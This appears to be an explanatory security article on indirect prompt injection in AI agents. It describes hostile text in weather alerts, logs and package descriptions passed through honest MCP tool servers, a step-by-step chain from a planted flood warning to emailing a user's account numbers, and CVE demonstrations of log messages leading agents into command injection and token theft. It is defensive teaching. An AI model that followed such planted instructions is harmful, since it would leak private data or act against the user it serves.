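# Untrusted External Data Feeds and Low-Privilege Tool Servers in AI Agents

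## What happens when an agent asks a tool server for the weather?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model itself only reads and writes text, so it relies on tools, which are functions in other programs, to do things like search the web, send email, or fetch a forecast. Many of the tools that bring in information only read an external feed, which is a regularly updated data source run by someone other than the agent's operator, and pass its contents on as text. Such a feed becomes a security problem when an attacker has written or altered part of the data, because the agent reads that data in the same place as its instructions. This can happen even when none of the programs involved is malicious and all of them work as their developers intended.

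A request for the weather shows how the parts work together. Suppose a user in Sacramento asks the assistant on her computer for tomorrow's forecast and any weather warnings in force.

### The host, its clients and the tool servers

The application she types into is the host. It runs the model, connects it to tool servers and controls what enters the context. The context is all the text the model reads before its next step: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. A tool server is a program that offers functions to the agent, and it can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine.

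Hosts and tool servers usually exchange messages over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. Before that, developers had to build a separate connection for every new data source, as Anthropic complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A year later, Anthropic donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation that it co-founded with Block and OpenAI, according to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A group of Core Maintainers now helps decide which proposals enter each release. The current version is named for its date, 2026-07-28, and the maintainers aim to release the next on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The main developer kits are downloaded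 close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

The Model Context Protocol limits how much of the conversation each server receives. In the architecture its maintainers describe, the host creates a separate client for each server, and this client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with that server alone. The host keeps the full conversation, while a server receives only the information it needs and cannot inspect other servers. The data that servers return is separated only until it reaches the host, which collects it from all of its clients.

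### From the question to the forecast

Model Context Protocol's beginner tutorial, *Build an MCP server*, shows the reader how to write the kind of server that the Sacramento request needs. The server offers two tools, `get_forecast` and `get_alerts`, and takes its data from the US National Weather Service. The reader then connects it to Claude for Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, which serves as the host.

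Before requesting the weather, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a short description and the inputs it requires. The host makes this list available to the model, along with the lists from any other servers the user has connected, such as one for email and one for files.

Her question then goes to the model, which responds with a tool call. A tool call is also text, in a fixed format, and contains the name of a tool and the values to give it. The tutorial's `get_forecast` takes a latitude and a longitude, so the model has to supply Sacramento's coordinates from what it learned in training. `get_alerts` takes a two-letter state code, here CA. The host reads the call, and the client turns it into a `tools/call` request to the weather server.

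At this point the host may stop and ask the user for permission. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the host show the inputs before sending them. The user therefore sees a request for the weather alerts in California. She has every reason to approve it, but her approval also covers the text of the server's reply, which has not arrived yet.

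The server now sends ordinary web requests to the Weather Service, with no password or key. For a forecast, it sends two. The reply to the first contains the web address of the forecast for those coordinates, and the server fetches whatever is at that address. For alerts, the Python version sends one request, which returns every active alert in the state. A request for alerts in Sacramento therefore also returns a flood warning for a county at the far end of California.

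What arrives is a structured record with many fields. The server picks out a handful of them and pastes each one behind a label. The tutorial comes in several programming languages, and the versions do not pick the same fields:

| Field in the alert | What it holds | Python and Go versions | TypeScript version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `event` | short name of the hazard | copied | copied |
| `areaDesc` | the places the alert covers | copied | copied |
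| `severity` | a grade of severity | copied | copied |
| `status` | whether the alert is real or, for instance, a test | left out | copied |
| `headline` | a one-line summary | left out | copied |
| `description` | an account of the hazard in free wording | copied | left out |
| `instruction` | advice to the public in free wording | copied | left out |

`description` and `instruction` are free-text fields, which can hold any wording rather than just a number, a date or a value from a fixed list. They are also the fields that make an alert worth reading. The versions differ in the same way on forecasts, where the Python and Go versions copy a detailed prose forecast and the TypeScript version copies a short one. So two servers that a beginner would take for the same program let through quite different amounts of outside text.

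Beyond this selection, the code does almost nothing to the contents. If a field is missing, the server fills in a default such as "Unknown". It doesn't limit length or check that the severity is one of the Weather Service's grades. The TypeScript version declares each alert field as a string, but that declaration only helps the programmer while writing the code, and the running program accepts whatever the feed delivers. This isn't careless for a tutorial, since the server does its job of relaying what the Weather Service publishes.

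The server joins the alerts into one block of text and returns it to the client, and the host adds it to the context. MCP also lets a server return structured data, with each value in its own named field. The MCP maintainers recommend that the server also return the same data as text, so that older clients can use it. The ingress is the whole path from the external feed through the tool server into the agent's context.

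The model then reads the context again, which now includes the forecast and some alerts, and produces either an answer for the user or another tool call. Ordinarily it writes an answer, for example that tomorrow will be clear and that a wind advisory is in force. But if it makes another tool call, it can choose any tool on its list, including the tools for email and files.

### Several authors in one text

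The context now holds text that several people wrote independently. The host's developer wrote the standing instructions, the servers' developers wrote the tool descriptions, and the user wrote the question. Even a single line of the weather reply combines two sources, since the weather server's developer wrote the word "Severity" and the word after it comes from the Weather Service's record.

A programmer who queries a database can put the command in one slot and the values in another, and the database will never run a value as a command. The language models behind today's agents have no separate slot for data. The host converts everything to tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and feeds them in as one sequence. It can mark where a tool result begins and ends, and developers train their models to give less weight to commands between those marks. This training makes the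 right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

Training a model to ignore every command in a tool result would break the agent, because tool results legitimately contain things to act on. The Weather Service's `instruction` field holds commands that the user wants the assistant to pass on, such as to stay off flooded roads or move to higher ground. The Python version of the tutorial server prints this field after the label "Instructions". Other tool results are meant for the agent itself. If a call fails because a departure date is in the past, for example, the server should return an error that explains the problem. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct the mistake and try again.

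The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol relies on this even more. Its maintainers removed sessions, the protocol's built-in memory of earlier requests on the same connection. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns an identifier in its result, and the model copies that identifier into its later calls. In their release post, the maintainers say they prefer this to hidden state because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools." This is sensible engineering, but it also means that an agent is supposed to let the text of one tool result shape its next call. Whether a sentence in that text should have such influence depends on who wrote it and why, and the agent often can't judge this from the wording alone.

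Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the agent, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker changes what the agent does by hiding instructions in data it reads, and the user is a bystander or the victim. In the Sacramento example, the description of a flood warning might begin with plausible lines about rainfall, followed by instructions for an AI assistant to do something unrelated to the weather. The user may never see those instructions, since she usually sees only the model's summary.

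An attacker who can write to a feed can do damage with false values as well as with instructions. A false value is a well-formed but untrue entry, such as a wrong temperature, that can mislead the agent. It contains no instructions and looks like any other reading, so its form doesn't reveal that it is untrue. False values and planted instructions need different defences.

### What the weather server can and cannot do

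By itself, the weather server can only send read requests to a public weather service and return text to the host. It has no password and no account. Its functions don't open private files or change records, and in normal use it sends out only a pair of coordinates or a state code. A tool server like this one, which can only read public data, is a low-privilege tool server.

In the tutorial, the host starts the server as an ordinary program on the user's computer. Unless the user has confined the program, the operating system will generally let it do much more than perform the functions the server offers, including read the user's documents. A dishonest developer could exploit this access or write tool descriptions designed to mislead the model. To guard against such developers, the Model Context Protocol maintainers require clients to treat a tool's annotations (the server's notes on how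 the tool behaves) as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

In this case, the weather server and the host both run the code that their developers published, but someone outside the operator's control wrote or altered the data before the server fetched it. Trusting the server is therefore not enough to make the data safe. A security team could read every line of the tutorial code and find nothing malicious. Cutting the server's permissions would help little, because it uses hardly any and would still deliver the hostile alert in full.

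The alert would enter the context the model uses to choose its next tool call, which could involve the user's email or files. How much could someone achieve by controlling only a few lines of a weather report?

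## Who can put text or numbers into a public data feed?

What an attacker can do depends on which part of the report they can write to. Someone who warms a thermometer changes one number. To insert a sentence addressed to an AI assistant, an attacker would need access to a text field, which few outsiders have in an official weather feed. The alerts in the Sacramento example show the difference because they follow a public standard that defines each field.

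### One alert, field by field

That standard is the *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) from OASIS, an international standards body. OASIS designed the protocol (CAP) as a single format for all kinds of emergency warnings, so that one message could set off sirens, television captions and telephone calls. The National Weather Service issues its alerts in CAP. Its web service delivers them by default in JSON, a common format for structured data, but developers can also request the original CAP message.

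The standard includes a sample severe thunderstorm warning, written as if the Weather Service's Sacramento office had sent it one afternoon in June 2003. This table sorts the main fields by what they can hold:

| What the field can hold | Fields | In the sample warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates, times and numbers | `sent`, `effective`, `onset`, `expires`, `altitude`, `ceiling`, `size` | sent at 14:57, expires at 16:00 |
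| One value from a fixed list | `status`, `msgType`, `scope`, `category`, `responseType`, `urgency`, `severity`, `certainty` | Actual, Alert, Public, Met, Shelter, Immediate, Severe, Observed |
| Free text | `event`, `headline`, `description`, `instruction`, `areaDesc`, `senderName`, `contact`, `audience`, `note`, `restriction`, `resourceDesc` | the storm's position and speed, the counties in its path, advice to take cover |
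| Codes, coordinates and links | `identifier`, `sender`, `polygon`, `circle`, `geocode`, `eventCode`, `parameter`, `web` and a few others | the corners of the warned area, the event code SVR |

A program can easily check dates, numbers and fixed lists. For example, any `severity` other than Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor or Unknown is an error. Codes and coordinates need more care than they seem to. OASIS requires a `polygon` to consist of coordinate pairs, but its schema (the machine-readable definition software uses to check a message) declares the field as an ordinary string. A program that runs only the schema check would accept a paragraph of prose there.

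The `parameter` field lets each publisher choose both the name and the value. Documentation from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, shows very different uses. One parameter holds the size of the largest expected hailstone in inches, and another grades a thunderstorm's damage as "CONSIDERABLE" or "DESTRUCTIVE". Two others hold free-text messages for mobile phones, one up to 90 characters long and the other up to 360.

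Genuine alerts contain commands by design. OASIS defines `instruction` as the recommended action for people who receive the alert, and in the sample it tells them to take cover in a substantial shelter until the storm passes. OASIS also wants the headline to be as "direct and actionable" as possible. One of NOAA's sample phone messages tells people, within 90 characters, to take shelter now and check local media. The National Weather Service (2017) notes in its field-by-field guide that most of its alerts include an instruction. A filter that removed every command would therefore remove the advice from most warnings.

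The `responseType` field contains commands too, but only from a list of nine values, such as Shelter, Evacuate and None. An attacker who controlled this field could send people the wrong way but couldn't ask an agent to forward an email. A server that relayed only such fixed values, dates and numbers would keep injected sentences out, but it would omit details that people need. Most of the nine values refer the reader to the free text. "Execute", for example, means carrying out a pre-planned activity that the `instruction` field identifies. This definition is reasonable for an emergency crew, but an agent that applied it literally would do whatever the `instruction` field described.

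How much free text a field contains also depends on the publisher. The Weather Service fills in `headline` from a template with the type of alert, its start and end times, and the name of the office. The TypeScript version of the tutorial server copies the headline and leaves out `description` and `instruction`, so it copies very little free text from this publisher. With another country's feed, the same code might copy much more, because CAP allows any wording in a headline and the length of about 160 characters is only a suggestion.

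### Upstream from the tool server

Between the weather itself and the tool server, an outsider could write to the data at seven points:

| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | Fields within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | physical access to the instrument, or a login to the station's computer | the measurements of one station |
| Volunteer or private station | a home weather station and a registration | the same, for the attacker's own station |
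| Issuing office | a forecaster's account, or a job there | every field of an alert, including the free text |
| Aggregator | an account or a break-in at the organisation that republishes the data | every field of every record it passes on |
| Place-name database | often just a free editor's account | place names and coordinates |
| Cache | write access to the stored copies | every field, and the age of the record |
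| Network connection | control of a machine on the route and a way around the encryption | every field, and sometimes the address of the next request |

Joining a volunteer weather network can take little effort. NOAA's *Citizen Weather Observer Program (CWOP) Data* describes a network of amateur radio operators and other private citizens who share readings from their own stations. Applicants fill in a web form, and NOAA can register a station once it begins sending data. According to Crater Lake Institute's *Appendix G. Descriptions of weather/climate monitoring networks*, these stations measure temperature, dew point, precipitation, wind and pressure. A dishonest volunteer could falsify any of these readings but could not fit a sentence into them.

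One false thermometer reading is unlikely to change a national forecast. Over 160 outside networks have added more than 66,000 surface stations to NOAA's observations, according to NOAA's *MADIS Provider Resources*, and NOAA runs quality checks on the data. A false reading matters more when a tool returns the latest reading from the nearest station, because the agent then receives that one number directly. If the network also publishes the name each owner gives their station, the owner controls a small free-text field as well.

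The free text of an alert comes from the issuing office. An attacker would need to get into its systems or work there, which is much harder than buying a weather station. But forecasters aren't the only source of this text. Some local emergency agencies still rely on the National Weather Service to generate non-weather messages for them, and it publishes these through the same service. The record contains a code that distinguishes the two, WXR for the Weather Service's own alerts and CIV for those from a civil authority. None of the tutorial's versions copies the code, so both kinds reach the agent under the same labels.

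Aggregators increase the number of people who can put text into a feed. The Weather Service encourages other organisations to redistribute its alerts, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency runs a system that gathers alerts from many authorities. A commercial reseller might combine several national feeds, translate them and add its own summaries. A developer who uses such a feed has to trust the reseller's staff and security as well as the Weather Service's. Anyone who broke into the reseller's systems could rewrite the free text for every customer.

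The tutorial server doesn't use a place-name database because the model supplies the coordinates. Other weather tools accept a town's name and look up its coordinates. Some use OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain and anyone with a free account can edit. If someone moves a town on the map, the user gets a forecast for the wrong place. If someone renames the town and the server includes the matched name in its output, the new name enters the agent's context. Other volunteers would probably undo either change, but lookups made before then would return the altered data.

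A cache stores recent copies of data so that a program doesn't have to download the same data again. The Weather Service recommends that users send requests no more than once every 30 seconds, so a busy service has good reason to keep a cache. An attacker who can write to the cache can change any field, or keep serving yesterday's flood warning unchanged. The `expires` field would show the warning's age, but the tutorial's versions don't copy that field either.

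Encryption normally stops a stranger on the same Wi-Fi from changing the data. An attacker on the network would have to control a machine that is allowed to decrypt the traffic, such as a company's filtering proxy. To alter a forecast, the attacker would then only need to change the web address in the first of the server's two replies.

CAP helps recipients detect changes made after an alert leaves the issuing office. The issuer can attach a digital signature, which lets recipients check who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Signing is optional, and OASIS forbids software to reject a signed message just because it can't verify the signature, though the software should tell the user that it couldn't. This rule makes sense for a tornado warning, where a lost message could lead to deaths, but it means that a signature protects only recipients who can check it. The signature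 covers the original CAP message, so a tool server that takes the JSON version can't use it. Signing also doesn't protect against a false reading that was already in the data.

The most accessible entry points to a weather feed mostly let an attacker control numbers. Writing free text usually requires a break-in or an insider, with place names as the main exception. False values are therefore easier to insert than malicious text, and they are also harder to recognise.

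### Why a false value is hard to detect

Suppose a fruit grower has an agent that reads the forecast every evening and turns on the orchard heaters if the temperature will fall below zero. An attacker who can write to a free-text field in the forecast could hide a sentence there telling the agent to leave the heaters off. A detector that scans tool results for commands to an AI assistant might catch that sentence.

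An attacker who can write only numbers would change the overnight low from −2 °C to 4 °C. The heaters would stay off just the same, and the detector would find nothing, because "4 °C" would be an accurate forecast on a milder night. The only instruction would be the grower's own, and the agent would follow it correctly. Someone would discover the problem only by comparing the number with another source or with the weather outside.

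An attacker can lie in the same way in a field that accepts only values from a fixed list, for example by changing a warning's `severity` from Extreme to Minor or relabeling a drill as an actual emergency. A false evacuation order is harder to classify because it is a command, but it has the same form as a genuine order and is meant for the public rather than the assistant. A detector that lets real warnings through would therefore have to let the false order through too.

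Experiments with malicious tools give some idea of how an agent handles false data. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a tool disguised as a helper for a YouTube search tool. The search tool requires input in an unusual format, with the search words followed by the number of videos to return. The researchers described the helper as able to prepare this input, so agents called it just before each search.

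For most searches, the helper worked as described. But when the request mentioned a certain presidential candidate, the attacker's server replaced the search words with a search for scandals about that candidate. The altered input was a few words and a number in the correct format, and it contained no command. In another test, a malicious tool altered the results of a web search tool that many agents use.

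To test how widely such attacks work, Li and colleagues built a scanner that automatically generates malicious tools and tries them against real ones. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. For at least 75% of these targets, a malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's work around the target, and in 68% of those cases it could also falsify information. Four existing defences, including one that looks for malicious prompts in tool results, failed to stop the attacks.

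These numbers don't carry over directly to an honest weather server. In these tests, the attacker had written one of the agent's tools and used a misleading description to get the agent to call it, so the defences that failed faced more than false data. With an honest server, the attacker can't rely on a misleading description and has to change the data upstream. In both cases, the agent finally takes a well-formed value and acts on it.

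### The Paris temperature spikes

In April 2026, someone may have put false readings into the data from an official weather station. The thermometer at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport showed sudden spikes on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. Each spike set the day's high, and people could bet on the daily high in Paris at Polymarket, a website for wagers on future events. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported for CNN, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, that one user won $14,000 on the first spike and another won $20,000 on the second.

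The second spike was stranger than the first. The temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was already falling when it rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reported that wagers on the two days totaled nearly $1.4 million, with more than double the usual amount bet on each day.

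Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the sensor data, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ wrote in July that weather sensors "may have been hacked". No official body has confirmed how the false readings arose, so it is unclear whether someone interfered with the thermometer or the computer behind it.

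People noticed the spikes because they had other data to compare them with. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company, had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings. He told The Spokesman-Review that it was "an isolated jump, at one single station". Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, also reported the readings to Météo-France. An agent that fetched only the airport's daily high would have received a single number that was plausible for an April day, with nothing to suggest it was wrong.

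The case also shows that a public reading can become worth falsifying without any change to the feed. Météo-France collects these temperatures for purposes such as air safety, but Polymarket let people bet on them. Polymarket responded by switching to readings from another Paris airport, Le Bourget, The Straits Times reported. This moved the incentive to a different thermometer. People who let agents trade, buy insurance or run equipment based on a public reading will create the same kind of incentive.

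Neither these accounts nor *Les Dissonances* documents an attack on an AI agent through a weather feed. The accounts describe suspected tampering with a public reading, with no agent involved, and the tests in *Les Dissonances* show agents acting on falsified data that did not come from a weather feed.

### Feeds that are easier to write to

Other feeds that agents read through simple tools, such as package metadata, are far more open than official weather alerts. Programmers share reusable code as packages through public registries such as npm and PyPI, where anyone with a free account can publish a package and write its description. An agent that helps a developer choose a package reads many of these descriptions, so an attacker can put whole paragraphs in front of it without breaking into anything.

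Strangers can put text into system logs, which seem much safer because programs write them automatically. Those programs record what outsiders send them. A web server usually logs the address of each page that a visitor requests, and a login service may log the username from a failed attempt. An attacker can put text into either without an account, and the fields often have room for a full sentence. An agent that investigates errors for an operations team would read these lines as a record of what happened on its own company's machines.

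Anyone with enough money can change the prices in a market data feed by trading, because an exchange calculates prices from trades. For a rarely traded share, it may not take much money. Trading lets an attacker change numbers in the feed but not insert text. Cryptocurrency feeds are an exception, because whoever creates a new token also chooses its name, which the feed may print next to the price.

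A developer could connect all of these feeds through tool servers with the same few permissions as the weather server. The feeds differ in who writes their data, and the list of permissions doesn't show that.

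## How can a server with few permissions lead to serious harm?

A tool server's permissions limit what its own program can do, but not what the agent does through other servers after reading the text that the first server returns. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends mostly on what else the user has connected.

### From a flood warning to a sent email

Suppose the user in Sacramento has also connected a server that reads her documents and one that sends mail from her account. Her weather server takes its alerts from a commercial reseller. An attacker has broken into the reseller's systems and added a few lines to the description of a flood warning. The theft takes three tool calls:

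1. She asks whether any warnings are in force. The agent calls `get_alerts`, and the weather server returns the warning with the added lines.
2. The added lines ask for a document that contains her account numbers. The agent calls the file server, which opens the document and returns its text.
3. The agent calls the mail server with the attacker's address and the text of the document, and the mail server sends the message.

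The agent can then answer her question about the flood as if nothing had happened. All three servers have done what their developers built them to do. The mail server received a normal request to send a message, with no record of where the text or the address came from.

The Model Context Protocol's separation between servers also remains intact, since the data passes from one server to the next inside the agent's context. The hostile text can take effect much later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes injected text that stays in the context and changes how the agent uses another server's tools, for instance by adding a hidden recipient to an email. A hostile warning could therefore have no effect until the user asks the agent to send a message.

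*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes the same chain as three systems: a source of instructions, a source of data and a destination for the stolen data. The agent connects them on behalf of an attacker who may have access only to the first. The weather server therefore doesn't have to be malicious, though it was in *Trivial Trojans* (2025), where it stole data from a banking server.

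*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested the chain with non-malicious servers, using one tool that fetches web pages, one that reads files and one that sends mail through Gmail. Like the weather server, the fetching tool brings outside text into the context. The researchers wrote the hostile text in three styles, tried each five times, and counted a style as effective if at least one try led to a confirmed theft. They concluded that attackers could exploit such chains consistently without tailoring the text to each target.

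Counting an attack as effective if it succeeds once in five attempts may be a fair test for a public feed, even though it favours the attacker. The attacker writes the text once, and each agent that requests the alert gives the attack another chance to succeed.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write in that directory.

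The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them.

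In the Sacramento example, the agent is the deputy. The user gave it access to her documents and mail. The attacker had access to neither, but supplied the name of a document and an address. Taking permissions away from the weather server would be like restricting the user who typed the file name at Tymshare, even though the damage came from the compiler's permission.

Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission. An agent can become unsafe in the same way, even if nobody changes the weather server. An agent that can only look up the weather has no authority worth misusing, but it gains some when the user connects her email.

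Tymshare first tried a new system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and can't give it one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

Either remedy is harder to apply to an agent. Separate lines of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent's tool calls all come from one model that has read everything in the context, and the host can't tell from a call alone whether the user or a flood warning prompted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to business systems, but it doesn't establish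 which actions anyone has authorised. OpenAI therefore advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules help people recognise combinations of tools that make the chain possible. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published the older one in June 2025. An agent has what Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the lethal trifecta if it has:

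- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent into sending them private data if the agent has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He advises people who combine their own tools to avoid this trifecta entirely. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, but it cannot control which servers a user connects. Users can easily overlook the third property, because a tool that loads an image from a web address can pass data to whoever controls that address. A link can do the same if the user clicks on it.

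In October 2025, the company that owns Facebook proposed a broader rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally

A session here is a stretch of work with one context. Meta took the idea partly from Willison and partly from the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs* that the Chromium developers' rule dates from 2019. Under it, programmers should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

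Willison's rule and Meta's differ mainly in the harms they cover. Willison's trifecta concerns only data theft. In Meta's rule, [C] also covers an agent that changes something, such as deleting a calendar entry or paying a bill, even if no data leaves. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) agreed that his rule missed these harms and welcomed the addition.

Meta is also more permissive about agents that need all three properties. It allows them to operate under supervision, with a human approving their actions or "another reliable means of validation". An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, for example by losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

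Developers applying Meta's rule still have to judge what counts as sensitive. The fruit grower's agent reads an outside forecast, which is [A], and switches the orchard heaters, which is [C]. The heaters contain no private data, so a developer who thinks of [B] only as privacy would approve this agent, even though a sentence planted in the forecast could lead it to ruin the crop. Meta's wording for [B] also includes "sensitive systems", and the heaters should count as one.

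### Five servers in one session

Applying either rule to one server at a time can give the wrong result. Suppose the Sacramento user connects five servers and a security reviewer checks each for Meta's three properties. The bank server can only show balances and past payments, and the mail server can only send email.

| Server | Reads outside content [A] | Reads private data [B] | Can send or change [C] |
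| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | yes | no | no |
| Calendar (read-only) | yes, in invitations | yes | no |
| Files (read-only) | no | yes | no |
| Bank (read-only) | yes, in payment references | yes | no |
| Mail (send-only) | no | no | yes |
| **Whole session** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

Each server has at most two properties, so all five pass. The session has every property that any of its servers has, because all of their results enter one context and the agent can call any of their tools. In set notation, if *P*ᵢ is the set of properties of server *i*, the reviewer checked that each *P*ᵢ has no more than two members. Meta's rule applies to their union:

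*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ *P*₃ ∪ *P*₄ ∪ *P*₅ = {A, B, C}

The union contains all three properties, so the session fails. A session can also fail with fewer than five servers. Of the 16 combinations of the mail server with some, all or none of the other four, 13 have all three properties. Only mail alone, mail with weather, and mail with files pass.

Some of the marks depend on details that a reviewer could miss. If the user wrote all her documents herself, they count as private data but not as outside content. One downloaded report among them would change the mark. Even the bank server carries outside text, because anyone who sends her a small payment can usually include a line of text.

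Removing any one property from the whole session breaks the chain, but the work this takes varies a lot:

- **To remove [C]**, she could limit the mail server to writing drafts, which she then sends herself. The agent might still open a document because a flood warning told it to, but it would have no tool for sending the contents.
- **To remove [B]**, she would have to disconnect the calendar, the files and the bank.
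- **To remove [A]**, disconnecting the weather server wouldn't be enough, because invitations and payment references also contain text from strangers.

She could also keep all five servers and divide them between sessions. One session could read the weather, calendar, files and bank but not send anything. Another, with a fresh context, could send mail and read her own documents. This would be inconvenient if she wanted the agent to email someone about a calendar entry, the sort of task people connect several servers for.

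Limiting the mail server works only if nothing else in the session can send data. The host might send data if it automatically loads images from addresses that the model writes in its answer. The weather server also sends a small amount of data, because each request includes coordinates. An attacker who controls the feed can read those requests, and could use the hostile text to instruct the agent to encode a few digits of an account number as a latitude. A weather tool that accepts a town's name would let the attacker get more data in each request.

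A single server can also have all three properties. One of the attack chains in *Parasites in the Toolchain* used only an email server, which received the hostile message, listed the user's old emails and sent them out. A reviewer who checked that server alone would catch the problem.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) offers some evidence that the risk grows with the number of servers. The researchers put one server under an attacker's control and varied the total number of servers. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injected text asks, was 47.8% with one server, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. These rates may be too high for the weather case, because a hostile server can use methods, such as misleading tool descriptions, that an honest server relaying a bad feed can't. Still, we would expect the rate to increase if each added server gives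 the attacker more tools to misuse.

### A log entry that led to a tool call

One of the clearest documented cases with a server that isn't malicious involves system logs. Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines, in units called pods, and mcp-server-kubernetes is a tool server that lets an agent manage those pods. GitHub's *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* (2025) describes a flaw listed as CVE-2025-53355 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

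The demonstration starts with a pod whose log contains a message addressed to an AI assistant. The user asks the agent only to fetch this log, and the server returns it accurately. The agent then calls another of the server's tools, which changes how many copies of a program are running. One of the values in the call comes from the log and contains an extra system command. The server pastes this value into a command line without checking it, and the computer runs the extra command. In the demonstration, the command only creates a small file, but an attacker could run anything that the server's account permits in the same way.

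Here, the agent followed instructions in a log, and the server built its command line unsafely. Version 2.5.0 of the server fixed only the second problem. GitHub recommends passing each value separately, so that no part of it can be run as a command. An agent could still follow a message planted in a log and shut down every copy of a program using valid values.

This case is limited evidence because GitHub doesn't name the model or report how often the attack worked. GitHub also rates the attack as complex and dependent on a user's action. The server wasn't low-privilege either, since the program that read the logs could also change the system. The case therefore documents returned text leading to a later tool call, but not an attack crossing from one server to another. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites it for that link between text and tool call, and assumes throughout that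 developers are honest and that the attacker controls only inputs or outside content.

A later flaw in the same server is closer to Hardy's story. GitHub's *MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026) describes a developer who can start pods but has no administrator credentials. The developer plants a one-line instruction in a log. When an operator with wider access has an agent read that log, the agent may follow the instruction and call a general-purpose tool with options that redirect its request to the developer's machine. The request carries the operator's access token, which the developer can then use to act with the operator's permissions. The full attack worked on a test system with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

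Version 3.7.0 fixed that flaw, but GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package* lists another, in versions before 3.9.0, that let attackers bypass a check on dangerous options and obtain the token again. It also lists a flaw in the server's read-only setting, which hid the more powerful tools from the list given to clients but still let the server run them if a call named them. Before version 3.6.0, an operator who had chosen read-only mode might have thought the server had few permissions when it still had all of them.

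### When only the answer can be wrong

If the weather server is the only one in the session and the host has no powerful tools of its own, an attacker can do much less, because the agent has no documents to read and cannot send or change anything. A hostile warning can still make the agent's answer wrong or misleading. Meta classifies misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome of prompt injection and doesn't claim that the Rule of Two prevents it.

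A wrong answer about the weather can be dangerous, even if the risk is lower than that of data theft or unauthorised actions. If an attacker's text leads the agent to report that a flooded road is open, the user may drive down it. No limit on the agent's tools would prevent this, because the user is the one who acts.

A session with only a weather server may still contain private data. If a user mentions that her house will be empty next week, for example, the model could include that in a web address. The information could then leave her computer if the host loads images from such addresses or if she clicks on the link.

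### Whether approval prompts break the chain

Human approval could stop the attack in Sacramento at the third step. The host would ask the user to approve the email before sending it. She had asked about flood warnings, so she would probably refuse to send her account numbers to a stranger. Meta considers such approval enough to remove [C] from a session if a person checks the content of each draft. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) urges developers to treat the protocol's recommendation on human approval as a requirement.

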